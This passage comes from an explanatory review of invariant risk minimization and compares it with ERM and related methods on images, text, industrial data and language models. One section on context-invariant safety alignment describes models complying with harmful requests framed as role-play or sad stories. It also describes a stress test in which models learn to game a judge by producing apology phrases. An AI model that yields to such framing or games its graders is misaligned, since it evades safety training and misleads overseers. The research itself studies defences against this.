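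Accuracy rose more for the five pairs whose biographies were most alike (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least alike (from 58.4% to 85.3%). Results for individual pairs varied a lot. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. For DJs and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points was smaller than its standard deviation of 13.2.

The other test put actors' names into film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, the team replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, usually in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each review unchanged, with the matching name and with the misleading one. These are the accuracies in percent:

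| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Matching name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

With $\lambda=100$, IRMv1 relied much less on the names than ERM did but was less accurate overall. With $\lambda=10$, its overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but it was still more sensitive to the names than with $\lambda=100$. On positive reviews, the model with $\lambda=100$ was about five points more accurate with Adam Sandler's name than without it, so it had begun to treat the name as a sign of the opposite sentiment instead of ignoring it. On negative reviews, a misleading name still lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. Averaging the two effects makes the model look less sensitive to the names than it is.

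### When the designer decides what varies

The two training environments in Colored MNIST have the same digits, label noise and label proportions, and differ only in how reliably color predicts the label. IRM's premise, that the unwanted feature's reliability varies between environments and the useful feature's doesn't, therefore holds by construction. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, methods that match the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve the task equally well. So success on this dataset is weak evidence for IRM over its rivals.

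The designer also decides how harmful the shortcut will be. If the swap probability at test were 0.15 instead of 0.9, color would be right 85% of the time, and the rule that ERM learns would beat any rule based on shape. At 0.25, color and shape would be equally accurate. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on one of the other two environments, the training data included the reversed colors, and ERM and IRM both reached 72% to 73%. Some of the text experiments are more extreme than Colored MNIST, because the shortcut is wrong in every test example. These are the ones with the words produced by the label, the biased selection and the biographies.

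Experiments with planted shortcuts can also obscure the fact that an unstable feature may still be useful. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* includes a version of Colored MNIST in which color directly affects the label, by an amount that varies between environments, so a model that ignores color loses information. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou changed the noise levels instead, so that shape became the better clue in training. With their prepared features, ERM's test accuracy rose from 35.6% to 71.7%, and IRMv1 reached 80.3%. A method that looks for the second-easiest clue to learn fell from 70.9% on the original dataset to 51.0% on this version, because its earlier success had depended on the designers' decision to make the right clue the harder one to find.

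IRM does not rely on that assumption, but it does rely on environments that reveal the shortcut. In these experiments, the people who created the environments already knew the shortcut. For Colored MNIST, they could have removed the color, and the grayscale model, which is trained without color, is more accurate than IRM.

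## Comparisons on natural data

With natural data, nobody knows in advance which features will keep the same relationship with the label across environments, so researchers cannot check whether IRM has found them. They can only train on some environments, such as certain hospitals or cameras, and compare IRM's accuracy with ERM's in another. Either result is hard to interpret. If IRM does worse, the training environments may not have revealed the shortcut, the researchers may have tuned the penalty badly, or there may have been no shortcut. If IRM does better, it may have found a feature that is stable in these environments but not in others.

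Some studies fall between natural and constructed data. They use real comments or medical notes, but the researchers select them so that the label coincides with another attribute at a chosen rate.

### DomainBed

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, the image-classification benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used to test tuning rules on Colored MNIST. The 2021 version compares fourteen training methods on seven datasets. Two of these are built from MNIST digits, one with colors and one with rotations. In the other five, the environments differ in ways that nobody fully knows:

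- **VLCS** combines four existing collections of photographs.
- **PACS** contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- **Office-Home** shows everyday objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- **Terra Incognita** consists of camera-trap pictures from different locations, taken from the data of Beery and colleagues.
- **DomainNet** covers 345 kinds of object in six styles.

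Every method was tuned with the same 20 random settings, three selection rules and three repetitions used for Colored MNIST. Doing this for every held-out environment required training 58,000 models. On the natural datasets, every method started from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large collection of labeled photographs. The table gives percent accuracies for models chosen using held-back images from the training environments. The averages over the five natural datasets are calculated from the published figures.

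| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Average of these five | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| Average of all seven | 66.6 | 65.4 |

Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet. On the other four natural datasets, IRM averages 68.5%, compared with 68.9%. V-REx and a method that minimizes the worst risk among the training environments also reached only 33% to 34% on DomainNet, so the problem there is not specific to IRM's penalty.

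IRM also trails ERM under the other selection rules. Holding out each training environment in turn gives seven-dataset averages of 63.2% for ERM and 62.0% for IRM. Choosing settings with test images gives 68.7% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM. Tuning on test images made IRM succeed on Colored MNIST, but on the five natural datasets it leaves IRM further behind, at 60.6% against 65.0%. One possible reason is that this rule uses only the final version of each model, which prevents early stopping.

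No other method did much better. Under each rule except the one that holds out training environments, the best average was within one point of ERM's, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report no statistically significant improvement over ERM. By comparison, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. The near-ties are also weak evidence about the methods, because many of them behave like ERM when their penalty is small enough.

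In the first version of the benchmark, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment affects which images appear but probably not which label a given image should have. For example, a picture of a dog should be labeled "dog" whether it is a cartoon or a photograph. This helps explain the results, because under this kind of covariate shift, which Ahuja and colleagues analyzed, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as the amount of data grows. DomainBed therefore mostly tests IRM where the theory gives no reason to prefer it. That makes it weak evidence against the principle, but good evidence that adding the IRM penalty is not a general way to improve image classifiers.

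Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that a broad negative claim can hold only for the settings tested. They question whether some of the tasks are possible, since a network trained only on realistic images may have no way to learn what cartoons look like.

### Later re-evaluations

DomainBed's results come from an earlier generation of image models, but its main lesson about strong baselines has lasted. *ERM++* (2023) built on ERM's good results and proposed a stronger version of ERM as the baseline for later methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that information about the test data can leak into the results even under DomainBed's rules, for example through the range of settings that researchers search. It recommends testing each method in several new environments and suggests starting from networks pretrained without human labels.

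Testing in a single environment had already distorted comparisons among IRM methods. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated seven of them: IRMv1, IRMv0, REx, Bayesian IRM, a sparse version of IRM, Fishr (which penalizes differences in gradients between environments) and IRM Games (which gives each environment its own classifier and averages their predictions). In the usual test environment of Colored MNIST, where the color is wrong 90% of the time, IRM Games did best of these last two and IRMv1, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. When the color was wrong less than 40% of the time, the order was reversed. Averaged over 19 test environments, IRMv1 and Fishr both reached 67.1% accuracy, and IRM Games reached 65.5%.

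The smaller batches that helped IRMv1 and IRMv0 also brought all seven methods closer together. Their averages on Colored MNIST ranged from 65.4% to 67.9% when each training step used the full dataset, but only from 67.7% to 68.8% with batches of about a thousand images. The difference between IRM Games' best and worst test environments fell from 8.8 points to 1.7. Many of the apparent differences between these methods therefore came from how researchers had trained and tested them.

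The same study introduces a method called BLOC-IRM, which modifies IRM Games so that it produces one classifier instead of several. Each training step has three parts:

1. Using the current features, take one gradient step in each environment, which gives one classifier per environment.
2. Average these classifiers into a single one.
3. Adjust the features to reduce the total risk of the averaged classifier, plus a penalty on its squared gradient in each environment.

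The penalty is necessary because an average of several optimal classifiers may not be optimal in any environment. The table compares average accuracies in percent on five of the seven datasets. The researchers planted the shortcut in the first two. CelebA contains real portraits, and the task is to detect a smile, but the researchers controlled how often smiling coincided with hair color.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Best of the seven earlier methods | BLOC-IRM |
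|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with added colors | 41.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Photographs combined with digits | 40.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 70.3 |

IRMv1 beat ERM by more than 20 points on the data with planted shortcuts and by almost nothing on CelebA, and it did worse than ERM on VLCS and PACS, the two datasets with natural environments. Five of the seven earlier methods did worse than ERM on VLCS, and six did worse on PACS. BLOC-IRM did better than ERM on both, but only by about 0.4 points, which is little more than the standard deviation between runs.

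### Toxic comments

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, by Adragna, Creager and colleagues, reports one of the more favorable results for IRM on real text. The task is to detect toxic comments on online news articles. In the full data, annotators marked about 28% of comments about Black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. A classifier may therefore learn to treat any mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.

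The researchers selected comments so that half were toxic and half were about a given group in every environment. Whether a comment was about the group matched whether it was toxic in 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, the same proportions as in Colored MNIST. The comments and labels were real, but the researchers created the changes in correlation through this selection. With each method, they trained a linear classifier on the output of a pretrained language model.

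The table gives ERM's result first and IRM's second, in percent. The last two columns measure unfairness in the test environment. The error gap is the average difference in false-positive and false-negative rates between comments about the group and other comments. The prediction gap is the difference in how often the classifier labels these two sets of comments toxic.

| Group | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment | Error gap | Prediction gap |
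|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 → 80.6 | 48.2 → 58.1 | 49.6 → 29.8 | 10.3 → 2.4 |
| Muslim | 84.7 → 81.1 | 48.6 → 57.0 | 48.8 → 32.5 | 9.8 → 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 → 78.7 | 55.7 → 60.5 | 38.2 → 23.6 | 2.3 → 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 → 80.3 | 63.0 → 62.5 | 26.9 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 5.4 |

IRM was more accurate than ERM in the test environment for three of the four groups, and it reduced the error gap for all four. But its accuracy was far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a classifier unaffected by the shortcut, and an error gap of 30 points is still large. They also used the test environment to choose the settings for both methods.

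A second test supports the idea that IRM relied less on the group. The researchers added an input indicating whether each comment was about the group, which made the shortcut easier to use. ERM's test accuracy fell by about 12 points on average, and IRM's by about 3.

They then tried to find out which stable feature IRM was using. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of numerical codes for its words. The two differ only in scale, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. IRM reached 62.3% in the test environment with the sum. With the average, it fell to 50% in both training and test environments, which is no better than guessing. Adragna and colleagues conclude that IRM had probably been relying on comment length.

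The evidence is indirect, because changing the scale of the inputs can also affect training. But if the conclusion is right, IRM met its objective without learning what makes a comment toxic. Length was a fairly stable predictor of toxicity on these news sites, but it might fail on a platform that limits comment length. Higher accuracy in one new environment could not have shown whether IRM relied on length.

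### Texts from several sources

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) directly compare IRM with balancing on real text in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They study *provenance shift*, in which the link between the source of a text and its label changes after training. For example, one hospital may supply notes mostly from patients with suspected drug abuse during model development, and notes from all its patients later. A model that recognizes the hospital's style would then overestimate drug abuse there.

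The team used three datasets that combine texts from different sources, one each for detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting a patient's death, and detecting hate speech. They selected training texts so that the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed this ratio for the test. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them without using the reversed data. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst combination of source and label.

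| Method | Drug abuse | Death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Repeating examples from rare combinations | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Discarding examples from common combinations | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

The last two methods make source and label independent in the training data, which is context balancing with the source as the context. Both did better than IRM on all three datasets, although the differences on the drug-abuse task were about as large as the variation between runs. Of the other methods, the two with the highest averages also used some form of balanced sampling. The same pattern appeared when the team replaced the source with the patient's sex, the race mentioned in a comment, or the genre of a text.

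The earlier analysis of grass and sand as environments predicts this result. The positive label makes up about 80% of one source and 20% of the other, so even a clue that is equally reliable in both violates IRM's constraint. Balancing the labels within each source removes this problem.

In the toxicity study, by contrast, half the comments in each environment were toxic, so label proportions could not cause this problem. This may partly explain why IRM helped more there, although the two studies also differ in their models, measures and tuning rules. Adragna and colleagues did not test balancing, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have done as well as IRM.

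### Oil wells and online shopping

Other recent comparisons use environments that arise in industry. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues, 2026) predicts *stick-slip*, a damaging vibration in which a drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins too fast. Sensors near the bit can measure stick-slip directly, but they are expensive and normally cannot send detailed data to the surface in real time. The model therefore estimates the severity of stick-slip from 60 seconds of surface measurements, such as torque and flow rate.

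Each well is an environment. The team trained on six wells from four oil fields and tested on three wells from two other fields. They compared an ordinary network with IRM and with adversarial training, which pushes the features to have the same distribution in every well. The table gives the prediction error, averaged over five runs. The last column is for the ordinary network after retraining part of it on the first 10% of the test well's data.

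| Test well | Ordinary network | IRM | Adversarial training | Ordinary network, partly retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRM reduced the error on every well, by 8.4% on average, compared with 10.9% for adversarial training. The gains matter in practice because the ordinary network detected only about 20% of severe episodes, while the best approach detected about 60%. Of the 2026 comparisons discussed here, this is the most encouraging for IRM, because nobody chose the differences between the wells.

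However, some of the gain may come from the network design. The IRM model had a larger prediction component than the ordinary one, and the team had tuned the shared design using the adversarial model. They also do not report how much the errors varied between runs. When some labeled data from the new well were available, briefly retraining the ordinary network worked at least as well as IRM without such data.

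*RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts what people will buy online based on which products they have viewed, put in a shopping cart or bought before. Each environment is a kind of behavior rather than a place. The idea is that people may view a product out of curiosity, so a preference that appears in all kinds of behavior is a more reliable sign that they will buy it.

The system uses the REx penalty on the variance of the risks, because the team found that it worked better than IRMv1. On three shopping datasets, the system's top ten suggestions included the product that a person went on to buy 14.6%, 15.5% and 9.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%, 13.6% and 8.7% without the penalty. UIPL, an earlier system based on IRM, reached 12.3%, 14.8% and 7.3%. The best competing system without IRM reached 12.6%, 14.2% and 8.1%, so by this measure UIPL beat it on only the second dataset.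 The comparison with and without the penalty is more informative than the one between systems, because the systems differ in many other ways.

This is also a loose use of the invariance principle. In IRM, the label has the same meaning in every environment, but here the model predicts views in one environment and purchases in another, so equal risks do not show that the same preferences explain both. On the second dataset, only 0.12% of purchases had a recorded addition to the cart, which made the cart data an unsuitable environment. Leaving out the cart data raised the system's success rate from 15.5% to 19.0%, a larger gain than the penalty produced.

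### Finding environments in a single dataset

Wells and hospitals come with labels that identify them, but many datasets are a single pool with no record of where each example came from. Qi and colleagues estimated contexts from such a pool, and other methods try to infer environments. Elliot Creager and Richard Zemel, who also worked on the toxicity study, developed one with Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021), known as EIIL. It has three steps:

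1. Train a reference model $\Phi$ on the pool with ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed, and divide the examples into two environments so that the model violates invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or a related method.

In the second step, $q_i(e)$ is the share of example $i$ that belongs to environment $e$. With $N$ examples, EIIL looks for the shares that make the IRMv1 penalty largest:

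$$\max_q\ \sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\|^2$$

Suppose the reference model identifies cows and camels by the landscape. Making all its predictions more confident would lower the cross-entropy loss on photographs it gets right and raise it on those it gets wrong. The derivatives for these two groups have opposite signs and cancel when the groups are mixed, so the penalty is largest when they are separate. One environment then contains every animal on its usual background, and the other contains all the exceptions. The link between landscape and animal is completely reversed between them, while shape is equally reliable in both if its errors are independent of the background. IRM therefore strongly penalizes a predictor that relies on the landscape.

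The same procedure does harm if the reference model already uses the right feature. If it identifies animals by shape, the second step separates the photographs where shape is misleading from the rest. This reverses the link between shape and animal from one environment to the other, so IRM would reject shape. EIIL therefore depends on ERM having learned the shortcut. Inferred groups can also have very different label proportions, as Chen and colleagues found for sentence pairs.

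On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was about 60% with ERM, about 79% with EIIL, and about 85% with a method that used the true groups. The images in Waterbirds are birds pasted onto backgrounds, so these results are not evidence about natural shortcuts. They are not direct evidence for IRM either, because the third step used a method that minimizes the worst risk among the inferred environments.

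Another difficulty is deciding when to stop training the reference model. A large network eventually memorizes the cows on sand, and its errors then no longer reveal the exceptions. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023), by Mohammad Pezeshki, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues, addresses this with two networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Each network also predicts the labels in the other's half. When a prediction confidently contradicts the label, XRM may train the other network on the prediction instead of the label. This makes both networks less likely to learn the exceptions and more reliant on the shortcut. After training, XRM assigns each example to one of two environments, depending on whether the network that did not train on it classifies it correctly.

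XRM can divide the validation data in the same way, so researchers can choose settings without human environment labels. Pezeshki and colleagues report that methods using these environments were about as accurate on the worst group as methods using human annotations.

Neither method can work for every dataset. *ZIN* (2022), by Yong Lin, Shengyu Zhu and colleagues, proves that learning invariant features from a single pool is impossible without further assumptions or information. The cows and camels show why. The table describes two possible worlds, with the share of photographs in which each clue is right:

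| | First country | Second country | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: landscape | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| World A: shape | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| World B: landscape | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| World B: shape | 77% | 87% | 82% |

Suppose both countries supply equally many photographs, with as many cows as camels, and the errors of the two clues are independent within each country. The pooled data are then identical in both worlds; for example, both clues are right in 69.7% of photographs. If IRM is told which country each photograph came from, it should keep shape in world A and the landscape in world B. A method that receives only the pooled data must give the same answer in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them.

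EIIL and XRM avoid this result by assuming that the feature a network relies on most is the spurious one. This assumption is often plausible for photographic backgrounds, but it would be wrong for the version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label better than color does in training.

*ZIN* instead divides the data using additional information recorded with each example, such as the time or place. This information must not help to predict the label once the stable features are known, and it must reveal a change in the link between each spurious feature and the label. The pool alone cannot establish either condition, because that would require knowing which features are stable. Tan and colleagues describe a similar limit for texts from several sources. If the source is not recorded and nothing else in the data can stand in for it, they consider it mathematically intractable to identify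 a change in its link with the label.

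## Invariance across contexts in language models

A language model's training text is rarely labeled by environment, but every prompt gives some information about the setting of a question. Language-model researchers call whatever comes before the model's answer the *context*. The term *prompt context* distinguishes this from backgrounds such as grass and sand, which are attributes of a single example.

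If each prompt context counts as an environment, a model could either adapt its answer to the context or give the same answer in every context. A poem about gravity should be different for a teenager and for a physics graduate, but the model should refuse to help with a crime however someone words the request.

### Using the environment instead of discarding it

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) argue in *Context is Environment* that IRM and similar methods remove too much useful information, and that models should adapt to each environment instead. Their alternative, *in-context risk minimization* (ICRM), gives the model unlabeled examples from the same environment before it makes a prediction.

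The medical test from earlier shows why this can help. IRM would reject the test result as a predictor, because a positive result means a 90% chance of disease in a hospital where half the patients are sick but only a 50% chance where a tenth are. The share of patients who test positive also differs, at 50% in the first hospital and 18% in the second, so a model that sees a few dozen earlier results, even without the diagnoses, can usually infer which kind of hospital it is in and give the right probability.

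ICRM repeats three steps during training:

1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a sequence of examples from it.
2. Predict each example's label from its own input and all the inputs before it, but not their labels.
3. Adjust the model to lower the total loss over the sequence.

In a new environment, inputs arrive one at a time, and the model predicts each label in the same way without further training. This approach assumes that successive inputs come from the same environment, or from one that changes slowly.

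Gupta and colleagues prove that the best ICRM predictor is the same as ERM's when there are no earlier inputs. As the number $t$ of earlier inputs grows, and if they reveal everything relevant about the environment, the loss in the training environments approaches a lower limit:

$$H(Y\mid X,\,X_{1:t})\ \to\ H(Y\mid X,E)$$

Here $X_{1:t}$ stands for the earlier inputs. The improvement over ERM is then $I(Y;E\mid X)$. IRM looks for features that make this kind of quantity zero, while ICRM improves on ERM when it is positive. If the two hospitals are equally large, the improvement is 0.06 bits per patient, out of the 0.43 bits of uncertainty that ERM leaves.

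The theorem about new environments is narrower. It assumes two classes with Gaussian features and infinitely many unlabeled examples. Under these assumptions, some in-context algorithm makes the best possible predictions if the new environment is closer to one of the training environments than to any training environment with its two classes swapped. The theorem includes this condition because unlabeled examples can reveal two clusters but not which class each cluster belongs to.

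The condition excludes an important case, the full reversal of a shortcut that is stronger than the stable feature, so the guarantee does not cover it. Suppose shape has a mean of $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, landscape has means of $+m$ and $-m$, and nothing else varies. A country where the landscape is fully reversed then meets the condition only if $m<1$.

The experiments used image classification, not language models, and followed DomainBed's rules for tuning. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds a check with each training sequence drawn from all environments mixed together. The table gives average accuracy (%) in new environments.

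| Dataset (environments) | ERM | ICRM, no earlier inputs | ICRM, 100 earlier inputs | Trained on mixed sequences, 100 earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (writers) | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Rotated digits (angles) | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Tumor detection (hospitals) | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Corrupted photographs (types of corruption) | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

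The first two rows fit the theory. ICRM starts slightly below ERM and overtakes it within 25 inputs, and mixing the environments removes most or all of the gain. In the last two rows, most or all of the gain is present before the model has seen any earlier inputs, and mixing makes almost no difference, so recognizing the environment cannot explain these gains. The larger network does not explain them either, because the same architecture trained without earlier inputs reached only 50.1% on tumors and 29.7% on corrupted photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences leads to better features.

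Adding information about the environment can also uncover an invariant relationship. In an example from the paper,

$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2^e+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_2^e$ is the average of a second input, $x_2$, in environment $e$. One could think of $y$ as a pupil's test score, $x_1$ as hours of study and $\mu_2^e$ as the average family income at the school. A model that knows the school average can learn a rule that holds in every school. ERM sees only the pupil's own family income, uses it as a stand-in for the average, and gets the effect of studying wrong if income and hours are correlated.

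None of these tests contains a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses, as color's does in Colored MNIST. Gupta and colleagues left such cases to later work and warned that a model might adapt to rely on a harmful correlation that predicts well in its current environment.

### Keeping safety behavior the same across prompt formats

A language model may refuse a harmful request in plain wording but comply when it comes inside a role-play or a sad story. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat each format of a request as an environment and train the model to do equally well in all of them. This is difficult because some formats are easier to grade than others. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but another model has to judge an open-ended one, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the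 judge's mistakes.

The obvious tool is V-REx, the penalty on the variance of the risks. With one multiple-choice format and one open-ended format, whose risks are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the objective is

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{(R_1-R_2)^2}{4}$$

Suppose $R_1=0.1$ and $R_2=0.5$. The penalty falls just as quickly if $R_1$ rises as if $R_2$ falls. The derivative of the whole objective with respect to $R_1$ is $\tfrac12\big(1-\lambda(R_2-R_1)\big)$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5, so above that value getting worse at the multiple-choice questions improves the objective.

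*Anchor Invariance Regularization* (AIR) removes this incentive. It chooses the reliable format as an anchor, with risk $R_a$, and penalizes only the other formats:

$$\sum_{k\ne a}\big(R_k-\operatorname{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, treats the anchor's risk as a constant when training computes the gradient of the penalty. Training can therefore reduce the penalty only by changing the risks of the other formats. If an open-ended format has a lower risk than the anchor, the penalty pushes its risk up, on the assumption that the model has fooled the judge. The penalty would also push up the risk of a format that is simply easier.

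Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above their average. All methods used the same groups of prompts. In the final tests, a stronger model, GPT-4.1, graded the open-ended answers. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a model handled every version correctly. The new prompts came from different generating models and procedures than the training prompts.

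| Method | Safety, familiar → new prompts | Moral dilemmas, familiar → new | Mathematics, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 → 13.7 | 34.3 → 14.7 | 64.6 → 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4 → 8.8 | 7.2 → 3.7 | 60.7 → 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6 → 60.8 | 59.9 → 47.8 | 63.7 → 61.1 |

On average, AIR raised this measure by 12.7 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.5 points on new ones. V-REx did considerably worse than plain GRPO on safety and moral dilemmas but about the same on mathematics, where a program can check most answers. This pattern fits the explanation that V-REx lowers accuracy on the reliable format, but the evidence is indirect because the measure combines all formats rather than showing the anchor's accuracy separately.

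The results depend on the measure as much as on the method. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model without this training, handled 85.1% of the new safety prompts correctly, but handled every version correctly in only 26.5% of cases. With a second reinforcement-learning method, AIR raised the average on new prompts from 30.2% to 54.8% but lowered the mathematics result from 54.9% to 51.3%.

In a stress test, the team replaced the judge for open-ended safety answers with a rule that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". Both GRPO and AIR learned to satisfy the rule. An independent judge found that only the AIR model had become safer, because the anchors still required correct behavior. This is good evidence that a small amount of reliable feedback can improve training when the rest is poor. It supports a modified form of REx, not IRM, since equal risks do not mean that one classifier is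 optimal in every format.

### Reasoning that carries over to other subjects

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies the idea to *distillation*, in which a small model learns from solutions written by a larger one. The small model might learn to solve a problem about dollar amounts but fail when the same arithmetic is about doses of medicine.

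To create environments, a large model reduced each of 50,000 problems to a diagram of its logical steps and then rewrote it as a problem in mathematics, medicine, law and science. Training computes the gradient separately for each subject. For parameter $d$, let $\bar g_d$ be the average gradient and $V_d$ its variance across the four subjects. The update is

$$\bar g_d\cdot e^{-\tau V_d}\qquad\text{with }\tau=0.5$$

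For example, a parameter with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an average gradient of 1 and no variance, so its update is 1. A parameter with gradients of 3, 1, 1 and $-1$ has the same average but a variance of 2, which shrinks its update to 0.37. ERM would treat both parameters the same. The small model trains only a compact set of add-on matrices, so a further step compresses the update to fit them.

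If we ignore compression and assume exact gradients, this mask changes the path training takes but not the points where it can stop. The factor $e^{-\tau V_d}$ is never zero, so the update is zero exactly when the average gradient is zero, and any benefit has to come from the path. In the river example, the gradients from the two environments cancel at the pooled rule, so masked training could settle there just as ERM does.

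The small model was LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023. These are its accuracies in percent on three reasoning benchmarks, using test problems from outside the training distribution:

| Method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| Four subjects, no mask | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Four subjects with mask | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

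IRM beat ERM by 2.4 to 4.0 points, one of the few favorable results for IRM itself in a generative language model. But training on the rewritten problems with ordinary gradient averaging (fourth row) produces about two-thirds of the full method's gain over ERM. The ERM results are also almost identical to those of the full method trained on a single subject, which suggests that the ERM baseline did not use the rewritten problems. If IRM and V-REx did not use them either, only the last two rows compare methods on equal data, and there the mask adds about four points.

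The mask's benefit also depends on how the problems are grouped. When Cheng and colleagues grouped unrelated problems at random, accuracy fell to 73.6%, 69.0% and 76.3%, lower than with no mask. Problems with different logic should produce different gradients, and the mask then suppresses useful learning. In another check, the team let versions of the same original problem appear in both the training and the test data, and accuracy rose by about ten points. A careless split could therefore have produced more than twice the mask's gain.

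Cheng and colleagues also measured how far apart the model's internal representations of the four versions were. This spread fell from 14.2 with ERM to 7.2 without the mask and 3.1 with it. The measure does not adjust for the overall size of the representations, so a model with smaller internal values would also get a lower score.

### Wrong answers as environments

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses IRM only to explain a surprising result. Developers usually discard solutions with wrong final answers before distillation. Tian and colleagues kept them and trained separate models on correct solutions, on an equal number of wrong ones, and on both together. The solutions came from Qwen3-8B, and the trained models had 3 to 32 billion parameters.

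These are the average accuracies in percent for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters after training on mathematics:

| Training solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong only | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

Across all five models, training on wrong solutions led to general reasoning scores an average of 12 points higher than training on correct ones. After training on general knowledge questions, the advantage was smaller, about two points on mathematics, and it disappeared or reversed for the two largest models.

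Tian and colleagues sorted the wrong solutions into nine kinds of error and proposed that each kind acts as an environment, so a model that has to learn from many kinds of flawed solution keeps the reasoning steps those solutions share. They call this their interpretation, and the experiments do not test it. They trained the models with the ordinary loss, without an IRM penalty or information about the kind of error. In the mathematics data, 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong solutions (71%) had the same kind of error, so there was less variety than the nine categories suggest.

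The analogy is also loose because the kind of error is a property of the text the model learns to produce, not of the setting the data came from. A better test would compare wrong solutions of one kind with the same number of wrong solutions spread across several kinds. Tian and colleagues also offer two explanations that do not need IRM, which are that wrong solutions slow overfitting and that models trained on them spread probability over more possible continuations before they reach an answer. The training method they developed from these findings gives more weight to examples whose loss is falling slowly, and it does not use environments.

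### Looking for what the answers have in common

The three training studies change a model's parameters. In "Against All Likelihood", Lopez-Paz proposes looking for invariance when the model answers a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant details could change the answer, and turn each into a prompt context.
2. Have the model answer the question in each prompt context, with its reasoning if possible.
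3. Show the model all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
4. Return the common part, or abstain if there is none.
5. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the common answer.

For a list of symptoms, the prompt contexts might be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. An existing technique, *self-consistency*, takes a majority vote over several answers to the same question in the same prompt context. Lopez-Paz's procedure uses different prompt contexts and keeps only what stays the same across them. This is a sketch without experiments, so we don't yet know whether it gives better answers than a majority vote.

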